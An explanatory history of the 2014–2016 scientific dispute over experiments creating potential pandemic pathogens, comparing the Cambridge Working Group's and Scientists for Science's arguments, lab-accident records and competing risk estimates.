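# The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science: the 2014–2016 dispute over creating potential pandemic pathogens

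## How two opposing groups of scientists formed in July 2014

In July 2014, scientists formed two groups on opposite sides of a dispute over laboratory work that can make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" until there had been a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Two weeks later, Scientists for Science replied that research on dangerous pathogens is essential and can be done safely, and that well-run laboratories offer better protection than limits on the types of experiment.

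The US government paid for much of the contested work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, "the board"), a committee run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), advised the government on such work. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some of these studies and asked the board for recommendations, which it delivered in May 2016.

### The board and the disputed terms

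The Department of Health and Human Services appointed the board's first 24 members in June 2005 to advise on the oversight of "dual-use" biological research (HHS, 2005). The board later defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern," meaning legitimate research whose results others could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Preventing such misuse is a matter of biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse) rather than biosafety (protection against accidents).

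NIH's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. They advise on policy but do not approve particular experiments (Begley and Morgan, Reuters, 2014). An NIH official calls their meetings.

"Gain of function" is originally a geneticist's term for a mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. In this dispute it chiefly meant work that could make a virus more transmissible or more virulent in mammals, but the two senses were often confused. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, pointed out that almost any experiment in which microbes evolve could count, including the routine work of a diagnostic laboratory and some of the work behind vaccines. Restricting the term to deliberate genetic engineering would not solve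 the problem, because it would leave out one of the two influenza studies that started the controversy. So a scientist who defended gain-of-function research might have had vaccine strains in mind, while a critic might have meant a handful of influenza papers. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, wrote that this ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

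It still does. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The policy covers work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a wider host range, if the consequences for society could be seriously negative. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected that the categories were broad enough to impede the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. (CIDRAP is the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy, which runs a news service.)

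The Cambridge group chose the term "potential pandemic pathogen", which is narrower than "gain of function". It means a pathogen that few people are immune to and that is likely to spread efficiently among people and cause serious disease. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (2014), which Edward Sylvester of Arizona State University co-wrote, added that the pathogen must not already be circulating in people, and gave the 1918 influenza virus and SARS as examples. Warmbrod and her colleagues preferred this term because it identifies the actual worry, a release that could do widespread harm, while "gain of function" describes only a kind of change.

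### The H5N1 papers and the moratorium

H5N1 is a bird influenza that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Virologists worried that it might evolve to spread more easily. In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers reporting that the virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. They did the research partly to tell public health officials what warning signs to look for in wild viruses.

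US officials asked the board to review the papers. It had no legal power over publication, but it recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, print the general finding and withhold the details that could help someone misuse it. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), by board members Imperiale and Casadevall, describes what followed. The journals would agree only if the details could be shared with public health officials and others who needed them. A World Health Organization conference, attended almost entirely by influenza researchers, recommended full publication. Then, in March 2012, the board's members learned that redaction would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible, so they could only recommend for or against publication. They voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish a revised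 version of Fouchier's.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it repeatedly. In January 2013 the same 39 researchers and one more ended the pause, partly, they said, because NIH had presented a draft framework for deciding which of these studies to fund. The final framework, issued that February, required a review above the level of the funding agency.

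This settled who would review new proposals for H5N1 work, but not whether some experiments should be off limits altogether. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, thought nobody had made progress on that question. In GBH's *Biologists Choose Sides in Safety Debate Over Lab-Made Pathogens* (2014), an NPR story, he complained that scientists kept publishing studies with altered influenza viruses and that each one "ups the ante a bit." The board did not meet between 27 November 2012 and 22 October 2014, and others tried to restart the discussion without it. On 18 December 2013, a group of scientists and the Foundation for Vaccine Research issued a statement, which Scientific American covered in *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*. Peter Hale of the foundation joined the Cambridge group seven months later.

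### The laboratory incidents of 2014

A series of mistakes at federal laboratories brought the argument back into the news. The fullest official account of two of them is *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the testimony that Thomas Frieden, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave to a House subcommittee on 16 July 2014.

In June, CDC staff moved anthrax samples they believed to be dead from a BSL-3 laboratory to BSL-2 laboratories. (Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with BSL-3 and BSL-4 for the most dangerous work.) On 13 June a scientist noticed signs that the bacteria might have survived. The agency recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, then concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. None showed symptoms.

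The influenza incident had happened earlier. A CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird influenza culture with H5N1 and shipped it in March to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where it killed all the chickens exposed to it. The department's scientists identified the problem in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. The third discovery was of smallpox vials from the 1950s in a Food and Drug Administration facility. They should have been handed over or destroyed some 35 years earlier.

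None of these incidents involved gain-of-function work; as Epstein noted, no one had modified a pathogen or built a new one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at the Harvard School of Public Health, connected them to the dispute in the *New York Times* on 29 June, reasoning that if the country's leading laboratories could make such errors, so could a laboratory holding an enhanced influenza virus. "We should be glad that it was only anthrax," he wrote, a line that the school's *Experiments with potential pandemic flu strains pose deadly risk* repeated. Unlike the influenza strains in question, anthrax is not contagious. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University who would soon help to start the opposing group, regarded the same incidents as exceptions that gave no reason to shut down basic science.

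The incidents also changed the main fear about the research. In 2011 and 2012 it had been that a terrorist might use a published paper. By the summer of 2014 it was that a virus might escape by accident, and a board set up to consider misuse was not an obvious body to deal with accidents.

### The dismissals

On Sunday 13 July, two days after the CDC released its report on the anthrax incident, eleven of the board's 23 voting members learned by e-mail that their service was ending. They were the last of the original 2005 members. Mary Groesch, the board's executive director, told them that their replacements had been approved and that, since they had stayed on for years beyond their first terms, "this may come as welcome news!"

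Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist, wrote on Twitter that it was a "bizarre time" to get rid of the board's institutional memory. Two of the eleven departing members told Reuters that they had received no warning. NIH answered that rotation was routine and that it had already renewed these members' terms several times. It planned to reconvene the board in the fall for the modest task of advising on educational materials for a forthcoming policy on dual-use research.

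Relman said in CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* that he had "some suspicion" the eleven were removed for their opinions, but no objective evidence. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to NIH's director on 28 July that the changes raised "serious questions about the rationale and motives", the Lincoln Daily News reported. Paul Keim, a former chair of the board and one of the eleven, rejected the idea. He said that a few members should have left each year, but that NIH had let this lapse while the board was idle and then had a backlog to clear. This seems the likelier account, because NIH removed everyone who remained from 2005, as a rule based on length of service would require, and Keim had no reason to be generous to NIH. Neither Keim nor NIH explained why the board had gone so long without a meeting.

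### The Cambridge meeting

The next day, 14 July, Lipsitch hosted a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the group attended in person and the rest by teleconference. They wrote a one-page consensus statement and put it online the same day. Four signers had just lost their seats on the board: Relman, Imperiale, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Osterholm.

The group was not a response to the dismissals, although the timing made it look like one. Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP and publishes its news service, said in the service's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* that the meeting had been in planning for weeks and that several members had belonged to an informal network discussing these issues since 2012. The anthrax incident could still have played a part on that timeline, and the group's statement opens with the federal accidents.

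Eighteen people signed as founders of the Cambridge Working Group. Avian Flu Diary's *Reshuffling The NSABB & A New Biosecurity Working Group Emerges* (2014) copied a list of 17 from the group's site on 15 July. That list omitted Lone Simonsen of George Washington University, who appears with the other founders in Avian Flu Diary's *Updating The Cambridge Working Group* (27 July 2014).

Most of the founders were laboratory scientists or epidemiologists. Besides Lipsitch, they included:

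- Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who had co-written a 2012 editorial asking for a clear scientific rationale for studies of this kind
- Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, a molecular biologist
- Richard Roberts of New England Biolabs, who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in medicine
- Alison Galvani of the Yale School of Public Health, who models epidemics
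- Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, who works on public health preparedness
- Silja Vöneky, a professor of public law at Freiburg and a member of Germany's national ethics council
- Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist about to start a fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania

### Scientists for Science

The other group began with three virologists: Duprex, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University and Sean Whelan of Harvard. In CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, Duprex said that they had long talked about doing something and had started writing about two weeks earlier, which puts the first draft within days of the Cambridge statement. He acknowledged that the statement was one of several factors. Another was a feeling that some people were "scare-mongering in the public" and that microbiologists could either stay quiet or explain what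 their work had achieved. Racaniello may have come up with the group's name. According to a reader's notes on his podcast of 20 July, left as a comment on his blog, he proposed "scientists for science" during a discussion of the Cambridge group.

The three revised the text with help from colleagues, including Kawaoka, and posted it around 28 July. CIDRAP reported that 36 scientists backed it, but the founders' list reproduced that day in a blog post, *Scientists For Science*, has 37 names.

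Most of them were virologists or other microbiologists, and some had a direct stake. The founders included Fouchier and Kawaoka, as well as Adolfo García-Sastre of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London, who had joined them in announcing the 2012 moratorium. Founders known for different work included Peter Palese, an influenza virologist at Mount Sinai; Christian Drosten of Bonn, a specialist in coronaviruses; and two Nobel laureates, the immunologist Peter Doherty of Melbourne and Harald zur Hausen of the German Cancer Research Center, who had linked papillomaviruses to cervical cancer.

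Duprex saw this closeness to the work as a qualification, "because ultimately we're the people working with these things." Imperiale and Casadevall later argued nearly the opposite, that the scientists closest to the experiments could not decide alone which risks the public should accept. Still, the two sides knew each other well. Earlier in 2014, Terence Dermody, a Vanderbilt virologist and a founder of Scientists for Science, had written a paper with Imperiale and Casadevall on the need for a national board to assess dual-use research of concern.

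## The Cambridge Working Group's case for limits

The Cambridge statement had two paragraphs, one about accidents and one about what should happen next. Individual members, chiefly Lipsitch, Galvani, Inglesby and Osterholm, made the detailed argument in papers and testimony.

### Accidents "over twice a week"

After mentioning the federal incidents, the Cambridge Working Group wrote that such incidents had been accelerating and happened "over twice a week" on average with regulated pathogens in American laboratories. Its statement gave no source for the figure.

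Racaniello objected on his podcast six days later, calling the figure a misrepresentation, according to the reader's notes below the Scientists for Science post on his Virology Blog. The notes do not include his reasons, but he made a related complaint on the blog about Lipsitch's *New York Times* article, which had also cited the number of incidents. He wrote that high-security laboratories must record even a computer crash as an incident, although it releases nothing, an example he took from Fouchier.

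Official counts support both sides to some extent. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of releases that the CDC received between 2004 and 2010, slightly under two a week. If reports were rising, the rate could have passed two a week by 2014. Eleven of the reports involved an infected worker, about one every eight months, and none of these workers died or infected anyone else. SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* reports that the federal program that oversees these pathogens counted 199 potential exposures in 2015, nearly four a week, and no illnesses.

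The group's figure was therefore about right for reported incidents but far too high for infections. A reader could easily have confused the two, because the figure came straight after a sentence about anthrax and smallpox.

### Why a new transmissible strain is different

The group's main point was that a new, transmissible influenza virus, unlike anthrax, could spread from one infected worker to the public. This point did not depend on how often accidents happen. The group noted that new influenza strains, once established in people, have infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the same comparison with other dual-use research, where an accident with most agents would do limited damage because of how they spread or because few people are susceptible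 to them.

Lipsitch told the board in October that lists of named pathogens were not useful because they did not account for the combination of transmissibility, virulence and novelty. He also thought the government's new funding pause put too much weight on virulence, and he called interrupting surveillance of natural viruses an overreach.

Lipsitch and Osterholm both cited a possible precedent, an H1N1 influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, probably from a laboratory, and circulated until 2009. Racaniello accepted the laboratory origin but thought that a clinical trial, in which researchers deliberately gave people the virus, was as likely a cause as an accident. Fouchier added that laboratories of the time had little containment. These objections are reasonable. The 1977 strain is evidence that an influenza virus from a laboratory can spread around the world, but it is weak evidence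 of how often a modern BSL-3 laboratory would release one.

### "Curtailed until"

The group wanted the assessment to be "quantitative, objective and credible" and to cover the risks, the benefits and ways of reducing the risks. Until it was done, the group said, the experiments should "be curtailed," which CIDRAP took to mean "stopped." Not every signer read the word that way. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote that autumn, in *The Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments*, that neither of them had supported a moratorium. Imperiale had also signed the Scientists for Science statement, because both groups wanted a discussion.

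Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a halt. In *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), an *mBio* paper they also submitted to the board, they argued that a credible assessment had to be both quantitative and objective. It should be quantitative because years of qualitative argument had settled nothing, and people with no personal stake should run it, as in peer review. Until such a process existed, they thought, no one had a sound basis for approving the work. They did not want a permanent ban on everything the funding pause covered, and they pointed out that the pause affected 18 of the more than 250 projects NIH was funding on influenza and coronaviruses.

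Casadevall distrusted this plan. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), he told the board that a laboratory cannot shut down and reopen like a factory, and that people would leave the field. He also said that opponents of the research were asking for a risk assessment because they expected the results to support their position, and that no number would settle the debate. He was right about what they expected. Lipsitch and Galvani had already written that they expected an assessment to find the influenza experiments unjustifiable, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought this "almost certainly" true. Their expectation does not make the request unreasonable, but it explains why they insisted that someone else carry out the assessment.

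### Lipsitch's estimate

On 22 October 2014, Lipsitch showed the board how the risk might be calculated. He used the insurers' definition of risk, probability times consequence, and took one year of work in one BSL-3 laboratory as his unit.

He started with CDC records of four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one influenza infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic:

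- Low: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
- High: 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or roughly 1 in 1,000

For the consequences, he assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people, as past ones had. The share of infected people who die could be 60%, as among known human cases of H5N1, or 1% if the virus were much weaker. The minutes give the resulting range as 2 million to 140 million deaths, which does not follow from these inputs. The correct figures are:

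- Low: 0.24 × 0.01 × 7 billion = about 17 million deaths
- High: 0.38 × 0.60 × 7 billion = about 1.6 billion deaths

Lipsitch and Inglesby's paper uses the same inputs and gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, so the 140 million in the minutes probably has a misplaced decimal point. The 2 million seems to be an error too, because the paper goes on to give an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 2 million deaths would be only 200 expected deaths. The same chance of 17 million deaths would be about 1,700. With the arithmetic corrected, the expected toll is about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year.

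An expected death toll is an average over many hypothetical years, and in nearly all of them nobody dies. The chance of a pandemic also grows with the number of laboratories. Lipsitch and Galvani calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If the chance of spread is 5% to 60%, the chance of a pandemic over the decade is 1% to 11%.

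Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might overstate or understate the risk. Laboratories doing this work usually have more protection than BSL-3 requires, workers may be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads among ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for people, may not spread among humans. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, which makes the BSL-3 infection rate look lower than it was, and some other countries have weaker standards.

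The 60% fatality rate is the most doubtful input. Racaniello pointed out that it includes only diagnosed cases, so counting any mild infections that doctors missed would lower it. Lipsitch and Inglesby later replied that there was little evidence of many missed cases, although they did not regard the matter as settled. The low estimate of 17 million deaths does not depend on the 60% rate.

### Fouchier's answer: once in 33 billion years

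In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, to which ten people had access. He started from the same CDC records and concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years, which he compared with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years.

His figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch's. The table breaks down the difference and lists the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, which *mBio* published the same day.

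| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts risk per worker, for ten workers | 3.5 | Many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Leaves out infections with bacteria | 4 | He kept the bacterial laboratories in the total he divided by |
| Better containment, equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
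| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the CDC records already had vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8, and only if treatment is prompt |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for the experiments |

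Fouchier reasoned that since the CDC records included no viral infections, the viral infection rate must be below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. But the usual statistical rule for an event not yet observed is that its rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of observations. That is about 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch used. Fouchier had a stronger argument that his laboratory was safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for this, and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much.

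Most of the gap comes from multiplying the effects of the protections together, which is valid only if each one works in nearly every accident. But in the CDC's anthrax, influenza and Ebola incidents of 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so people in the receiving laboratory had no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine. If Lipsitch's 0.2% is right and just one infection in a thousand bypasses all the protections in this way, those infections alone would make a pandemic about 40,000 times likelier than Fouchier's estimate. That would still be less than one pandemic in 800,000 years, so this argument does more to discredit Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years than to establish Lipsitch's.

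Osterholm had told the board in October that any calculation of risk and benefit must assume that all humans make mistakes, adding that this was not a judgment on anyone. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Gavin Huntley-Fenner, who had told a National Academy of Sciences symposium that even the most experienced workers sometimes cut corners. They also cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. If the people involved often do not know what went wrong, it is hard to be confident that they would notice in time to start a quarantine.

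The two sides also disagreed about what the ferret experiments meant for people. Fouchier argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets, so they would probably spread less well in people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," and that the experiments were supposed to help predict which natural viruses threatened people. If the results do not apply to humans, both the risk and the benefit are smaller. Fouchier had already argued that an animal model can still teach researchers the basics of how viruses spread. That is a fair defense of the work as basic science, but a weaker defense of using it to predict pandemics.

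Finally, Fouchier argued that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next influenza pandemic, since natural ones have come about every 30 years. This holds even on Lipsitch's figures, unless dozens of laboratories each posed the highest risk in his range. But Lipsitch and Galvani were concerned with the risk that the experiments add, and a high natural risk does not make that additional risk acceptable.

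In April 2015, Fouchier answered another critic, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, he rejected such arguments as grounds for restricting a line of virus research. The government-commissioned assessment later put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That range is somewhat below Lipsitch's, since his covered a single laboratory, and vastly above Fouchier's.

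### The Nuremberg Code and safer methods

The group also wanted researchers to choose safer approaches "whenever possible." Lipsitch and Galvani had made an ethical argument for this in May 2014, based on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They cited its requirements that the problem be important enough to justify the risk and that the experiment promise benefits to society that no other method could provide.

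The Nuremberg Code protects people who take part in an experiment. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that its principles apply even more strongly to people who never agreed to take part, such as everyone a pandemic might reach. Their argument depends on the disputed risk estimates, though, because a risk as low as once in 33 billion years would not need special justification.

The health department's rules for funding H5N1 and H7N9 studies already required that there be no safer way "to address the same scientific question." Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the test to be whether there was a safer way to get the same public health benefit, which is a much harder requirement to meet. The experiment may be the only way to establish whether H5N1 can become transmissible among mammals, and Casadevall told the board that the only other way to find out would have been an actual pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby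 accepted that no other method could have proved it definitively, but replied that governments should have been preparing for an H5N1 pandemic anyway and that they had seen no effect of the experiments on those preparations.

Lipsitch and Galvani's alternatives included computer modeling, experiments on parts of a virus rather than the whole, and studies of seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. They thought these would often be cheaper and would let researchers examine more variants. They conceded that fully understanding transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses.

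### Comparing research portfolios

Lipsitch offered the board a way to judge the benefits without predicting each experiment's results. Because funders have limited money, whatever they spend on these experiments is unavailable for other work, so he suggested comparing two portfolios of equal cost. One would include experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, along with other influenza research, surveillance and vaccine development. The other would leave those experiments out and spend the money on more of the other work. The board would need to ask whether the added benefit was worth the risk only if the first portfolio was expected to bring greater benefits.

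Lipsitch and Inglesby also answered the argument that basic research brings unexpected benefits. They agreed that it does, but said that other research funded with the same money would too. Unexpected benefits are therefore a reason to fund science in general, and they favor experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens only if someone can show that such experiments are more likely than others to produce them.

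Bill Sheridan, the chief medical officer of the drug company BioCryst, objected that the comparison relied on the prospect of new antiviral drugs or a universal influenza vaccine, and that neither was easy to develop. One antiviral, peramivir, had taken 15 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to approval. His objection is a good reason not to overrate the second portfolio, but the comparison can take the chance of failure into account. Estimating what each portfolio would achieve is a greater difficulty. Lipsitch himself told the board that evaluating the benefits would be the hardest part.

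### A modern Asilomar and international rules

The group proposed starting with a modern version of Asilomar, the 1975 California conference where scientists proposed rules for recombinant DNA research. It did not say who should attend. Evans, the bioethicist, wanted all parts of society to take part, and Lipsitch and Galvani wanted an international discussion not dominated by the people doing or funding the experiments. But according to the reader's notes on Racaniello's podcast, he expected the Cambridge group itself to dominate such a conference.

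Inglesby told the board that a purely American solution would not be enough. No international rules specified where researchers could do such experiments or what skills and facilities they needed. Countries were building more BSL-3 laboratories, and scientists had an incentive to take up the work, so within a few years hundreds of institutions might be doing it. Existing American policy on dual-use research was inadequate even within the United States, because it covered only 15 agents and toxins and did not deal with accidents.

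In their paper, he and Lipsitch added that governments usually learned of such work in other countries only when a journal published it. Osterholm worried about publication itself. He asked the board to consider what would happen if the results spread widely and laboratories with lower safety standards repeated the experiments.

This argument complicates the group's own request, because if the greatest danger lies in less careful laboratories abroad, a halt to American funding would not remove it and might leave more of the work to them. Inglesby answered that the United States was setting a precedent and other nations would follow. The United States had some leverage as a major funder of the research, including some of Fouchier's work in Rotterdam, but it had none over laboratories that other governments funded.

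## The Scientists for Science case for continuing the research

The Scientists for Science statement defended research on "potentially dangerous pathogens" in general, which includes much work that the Cambridge group did not object to. CIDRAP pointed out at the time that the statement did not use the phrase "gain of function". A microbiologist could therefore sign it without a firm view on the influenza experiments. Within two days 13 more scientists had signed, including Ian Lipkin of Columbia University and, as private individuals, three scientists from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which is part of NIH. By mid-August each group's website listed more than a hundred supporters, NPR reported.

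### The statement

Scientists for Science began by saying they were confident that research on dangerous pathogens can be done safely and is essential for understanding, preventing and treating disease. They gave no accident figures of their own to counter the Cambridge group's statement that accidents were happening "over twice a week."

They added that it is difficult to weigh risks against benefits accurately because the results of research "are often unanticipated and accrue over time." This difficulty is real but favors neither side, since someone who cannot estimate the benefits of an experiment cannot show that they exceed the risks. Imperiale and Casadevall, of the Cambridge group, also doubted numerical estimates, but they still thought an assessment worthwhile because it would make people examine each variable and might lead to better experiments and safety procedures.

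Scientists for Science disagreed most sharply with the Cambridge group over how to protect the public. It called the safe operation of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories "our most important line of defense, as opposed to limiting the types of experiments." Good containment makes an escape less likely, while limiting experiments reduces the harm an escape could do. A government could do both, and Scientists for Science did not explain why safe operation would make limits unnecessary.

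The group also rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists there were dealing with a new technology that had few rules, whereas by 2014 research on dangerous pathogens had to pass several checks. Federal regulations covered the pathogens on the government's "select agent" list. For other pathogens, scientists and funding agencies reviewed the research plans, and safety committees approved or improved the measures for reducing risk.

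This description is broadly accurate, but two people who signed the statement doubted that local reviewers could judge the riskiest experiments. In *Talking Points*, his notes for the board's October meeting, Lipkin (2014) wrote that many institutions lacked the expertise for a rigorous review and might have a conflict of interest. He wanted a federal panel to conduct a second review. Imperiale, writing with Casadevall, thought that institutional biosafety committees were not capable of judging whether research was "dual-use research of concern".

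Finally, the group suggested that a neutral body organize a meeting, and named the International Union of Microbiological Societies, the American Society for Microbiology and national academies of science as candidates. It wanted outside experts to assess specific experiments in existing laboratories, which is reasonable because an average for all BSL-3 laboratories may not apply to Kawaoka's or Fouchier's. The choice of hosts is more questionable, since microbiological societies represent the profession whose work was in dispute, and a critic from public health might not have considered them neutral. The American Society for Microbiology asked the National Academy of Sciences to take the lead, and the academy was planning a symposium by August.

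### Basic knowledge and existing oversight

Two of the group's founders, Duprex and Kawaoka, made a more detailed case to the board on 22 October 2014. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital also defended the research. The hospital works with the World Health Organization (WHO) to monitor influenza and choose strains for vaccines.

According to the NSABB minutes, Duprex said that influenza studies had revealed how the virus works, shown that bird viruses can spread between mammals, helped vaccine production, and given public health officials better information. He reminded the board that the benefits of basic science can take years to appear. His examples from outside influenza were the work that led to the measles vaccine and the use of measles virus to put cancers into remission.

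Duprex used the measles examples to show that the term "gain of function" was too broad. The examples are not evidence for creating potential pandemic pathogens, because neither project aimed to make a virus more dangerous to people. The same limit applies to a later defense, *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023). *The Epistemic Value* traces the approach from the discovery that DNA is the genetic material to synthetic insulin. It establishes that giving an organism a new function is a powerful way to identify causes, but that does not settle whether the knowledge is worth the risk for a pandemic virus.

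Kawaoka concentrated on safeguards. His laboratory at Wisconsin had backup systems for power failures, and staff needed training and security clearance. A biosafety committee had to approve his experiments, a university task force reviewed the program's security, and federal inspectors made both annual and unannounced visits. He also argued that researchers could not always use milder viruses instead. Highly pathogenic viruses grow faster and infect more organs, he said, so results from a mild strain could be misleading.

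The defenders also pointed to their safety record. Schultz-Cherry said that even when laboratories had taken fewer precautions, blood tests had found no infections among staff. Daniel Perez, a virologist at the University of Maryland, said that no American laboratory had caused an outbreak of highly pathogenic influenza in poultry in more than a century. He also said that no laboratory release of an influenza virus had killed anyone, which can be true only if the 1977 H1N1 strain did not escape from a laboratory.

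A clean record is encouraging, but its value depends on how many people worked with these viruses and for how long. James LeDuc, an incoming board member, suggested collecting the negative blood tests to help quantify the risk. Those results could have narrowed the gap between Lipsitch's estimate and Fouchier's, since both relied on general CDC figures.

### Vaccines

Kawaoka's most concrete example of a benefit was an H5N1 vaccine strain. Manufacturers had struggled to produce enough vaccine because the available strains grew poorly. His strain grew more than ten times as well as the natural virus, although it was also slightly more harmful to mice. He had voluntarily suspended this work in response to the recent regulations. Schultz-Cherry added that the lack of a fast-growing strain had contributed to vaccine shortages in 2009. She also gave the best example of an unforeseen benefit. Researchers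 studying why some H5 viruses are so severe had no particular public health goal, but without their findings nobody would have known how to make H5 vaccines safely.

Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research, a founder of the Cambridge group, told the board that his foundation had polled vaccine makers, and none of the companies that responded saw any advantage in gain-of-function research for developing vaccines. He said a manufacturer's first step is to weaken the virus. He thought the companies kept quiet out of politeness and because they received government money.

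The poll is hard to weigh because the minutes do not give the number of companies or the wording of the question. The foundation was not neutral either. Wain-Hobson, who was also affiliated with it, had called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function experiments a year earlier in *Pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). But the foundation's critics could have tested the result by asking the manufacturers, and Hale urged the board to do so.

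His view had some support outside the foundation. In a letter in NIH's *Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2016), Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the work of Fouchier and Kawaoka had not changed vaccine design or the ability to respond to a pandemic. Salzberg had co-founded a project that sequenced more than 10,000 influenza samples. He wanted a permanent ban, which went further than the Cambridge statement.

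Kawaoka and the companies could both be right, because they may have had different experiments in mind. The Infectious Diseases Society of America told the board in 2015 that manufacturers had been adapting influenza viruses to grow in eggs or cells since the 1940s. This is gain of function in the broad sense, and the companies in Hale's poll were presumably not dismissing their own production methods. Although Kawaoka's strain shows the value of a virus that grows well in production, it is not evidence that vaccine makers need viruses that spread better between mammals.

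Osterholm also argued that findings help only if someone acts on them. He told the board that at least one patient in Cambodia had caught the H5N1 strain that the ferret research had identified, yet no drug company had shown interest in making a vaccine against it. Nothing obliges companies to use such findings, so he thought an assessment should allow for the possibility of no benefit.

Lipsitch gave the example of H7N9, another bird influenza. By 2013 scientists knew that it had infected people, that the natural virus spread efficiently between ferrets, and that it had probably passed from person to person four times. He said the only response was a temporary closure of poultry markets. Schultz-Cherry answered that WHO had responded immediately and that a vaccine was ready, although the decision to use it was not WHO's. Her answer is a fair defense of the world's preparations for H7N9 but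 a weaker defense of enhancing viruses, because the warning had come from a natural virus that was already infecting people.

### Surveillance

Schultz-Cherry mainly argued that gain-of-function studies were crucial for identifying the highest-risk strains, and so for choosing which threats to prepare for. The list of animal viruses that might need a vaccine is long and changes quickly, and she put the cost of creating each "seed vaccine," the starting point for production, at $50,000. At that price, a million dollars would pay for twenty candidates, so ranking the strains better saves little at this stage. It would matter more when a government had to decide which vaccine to manufacture in bulk.

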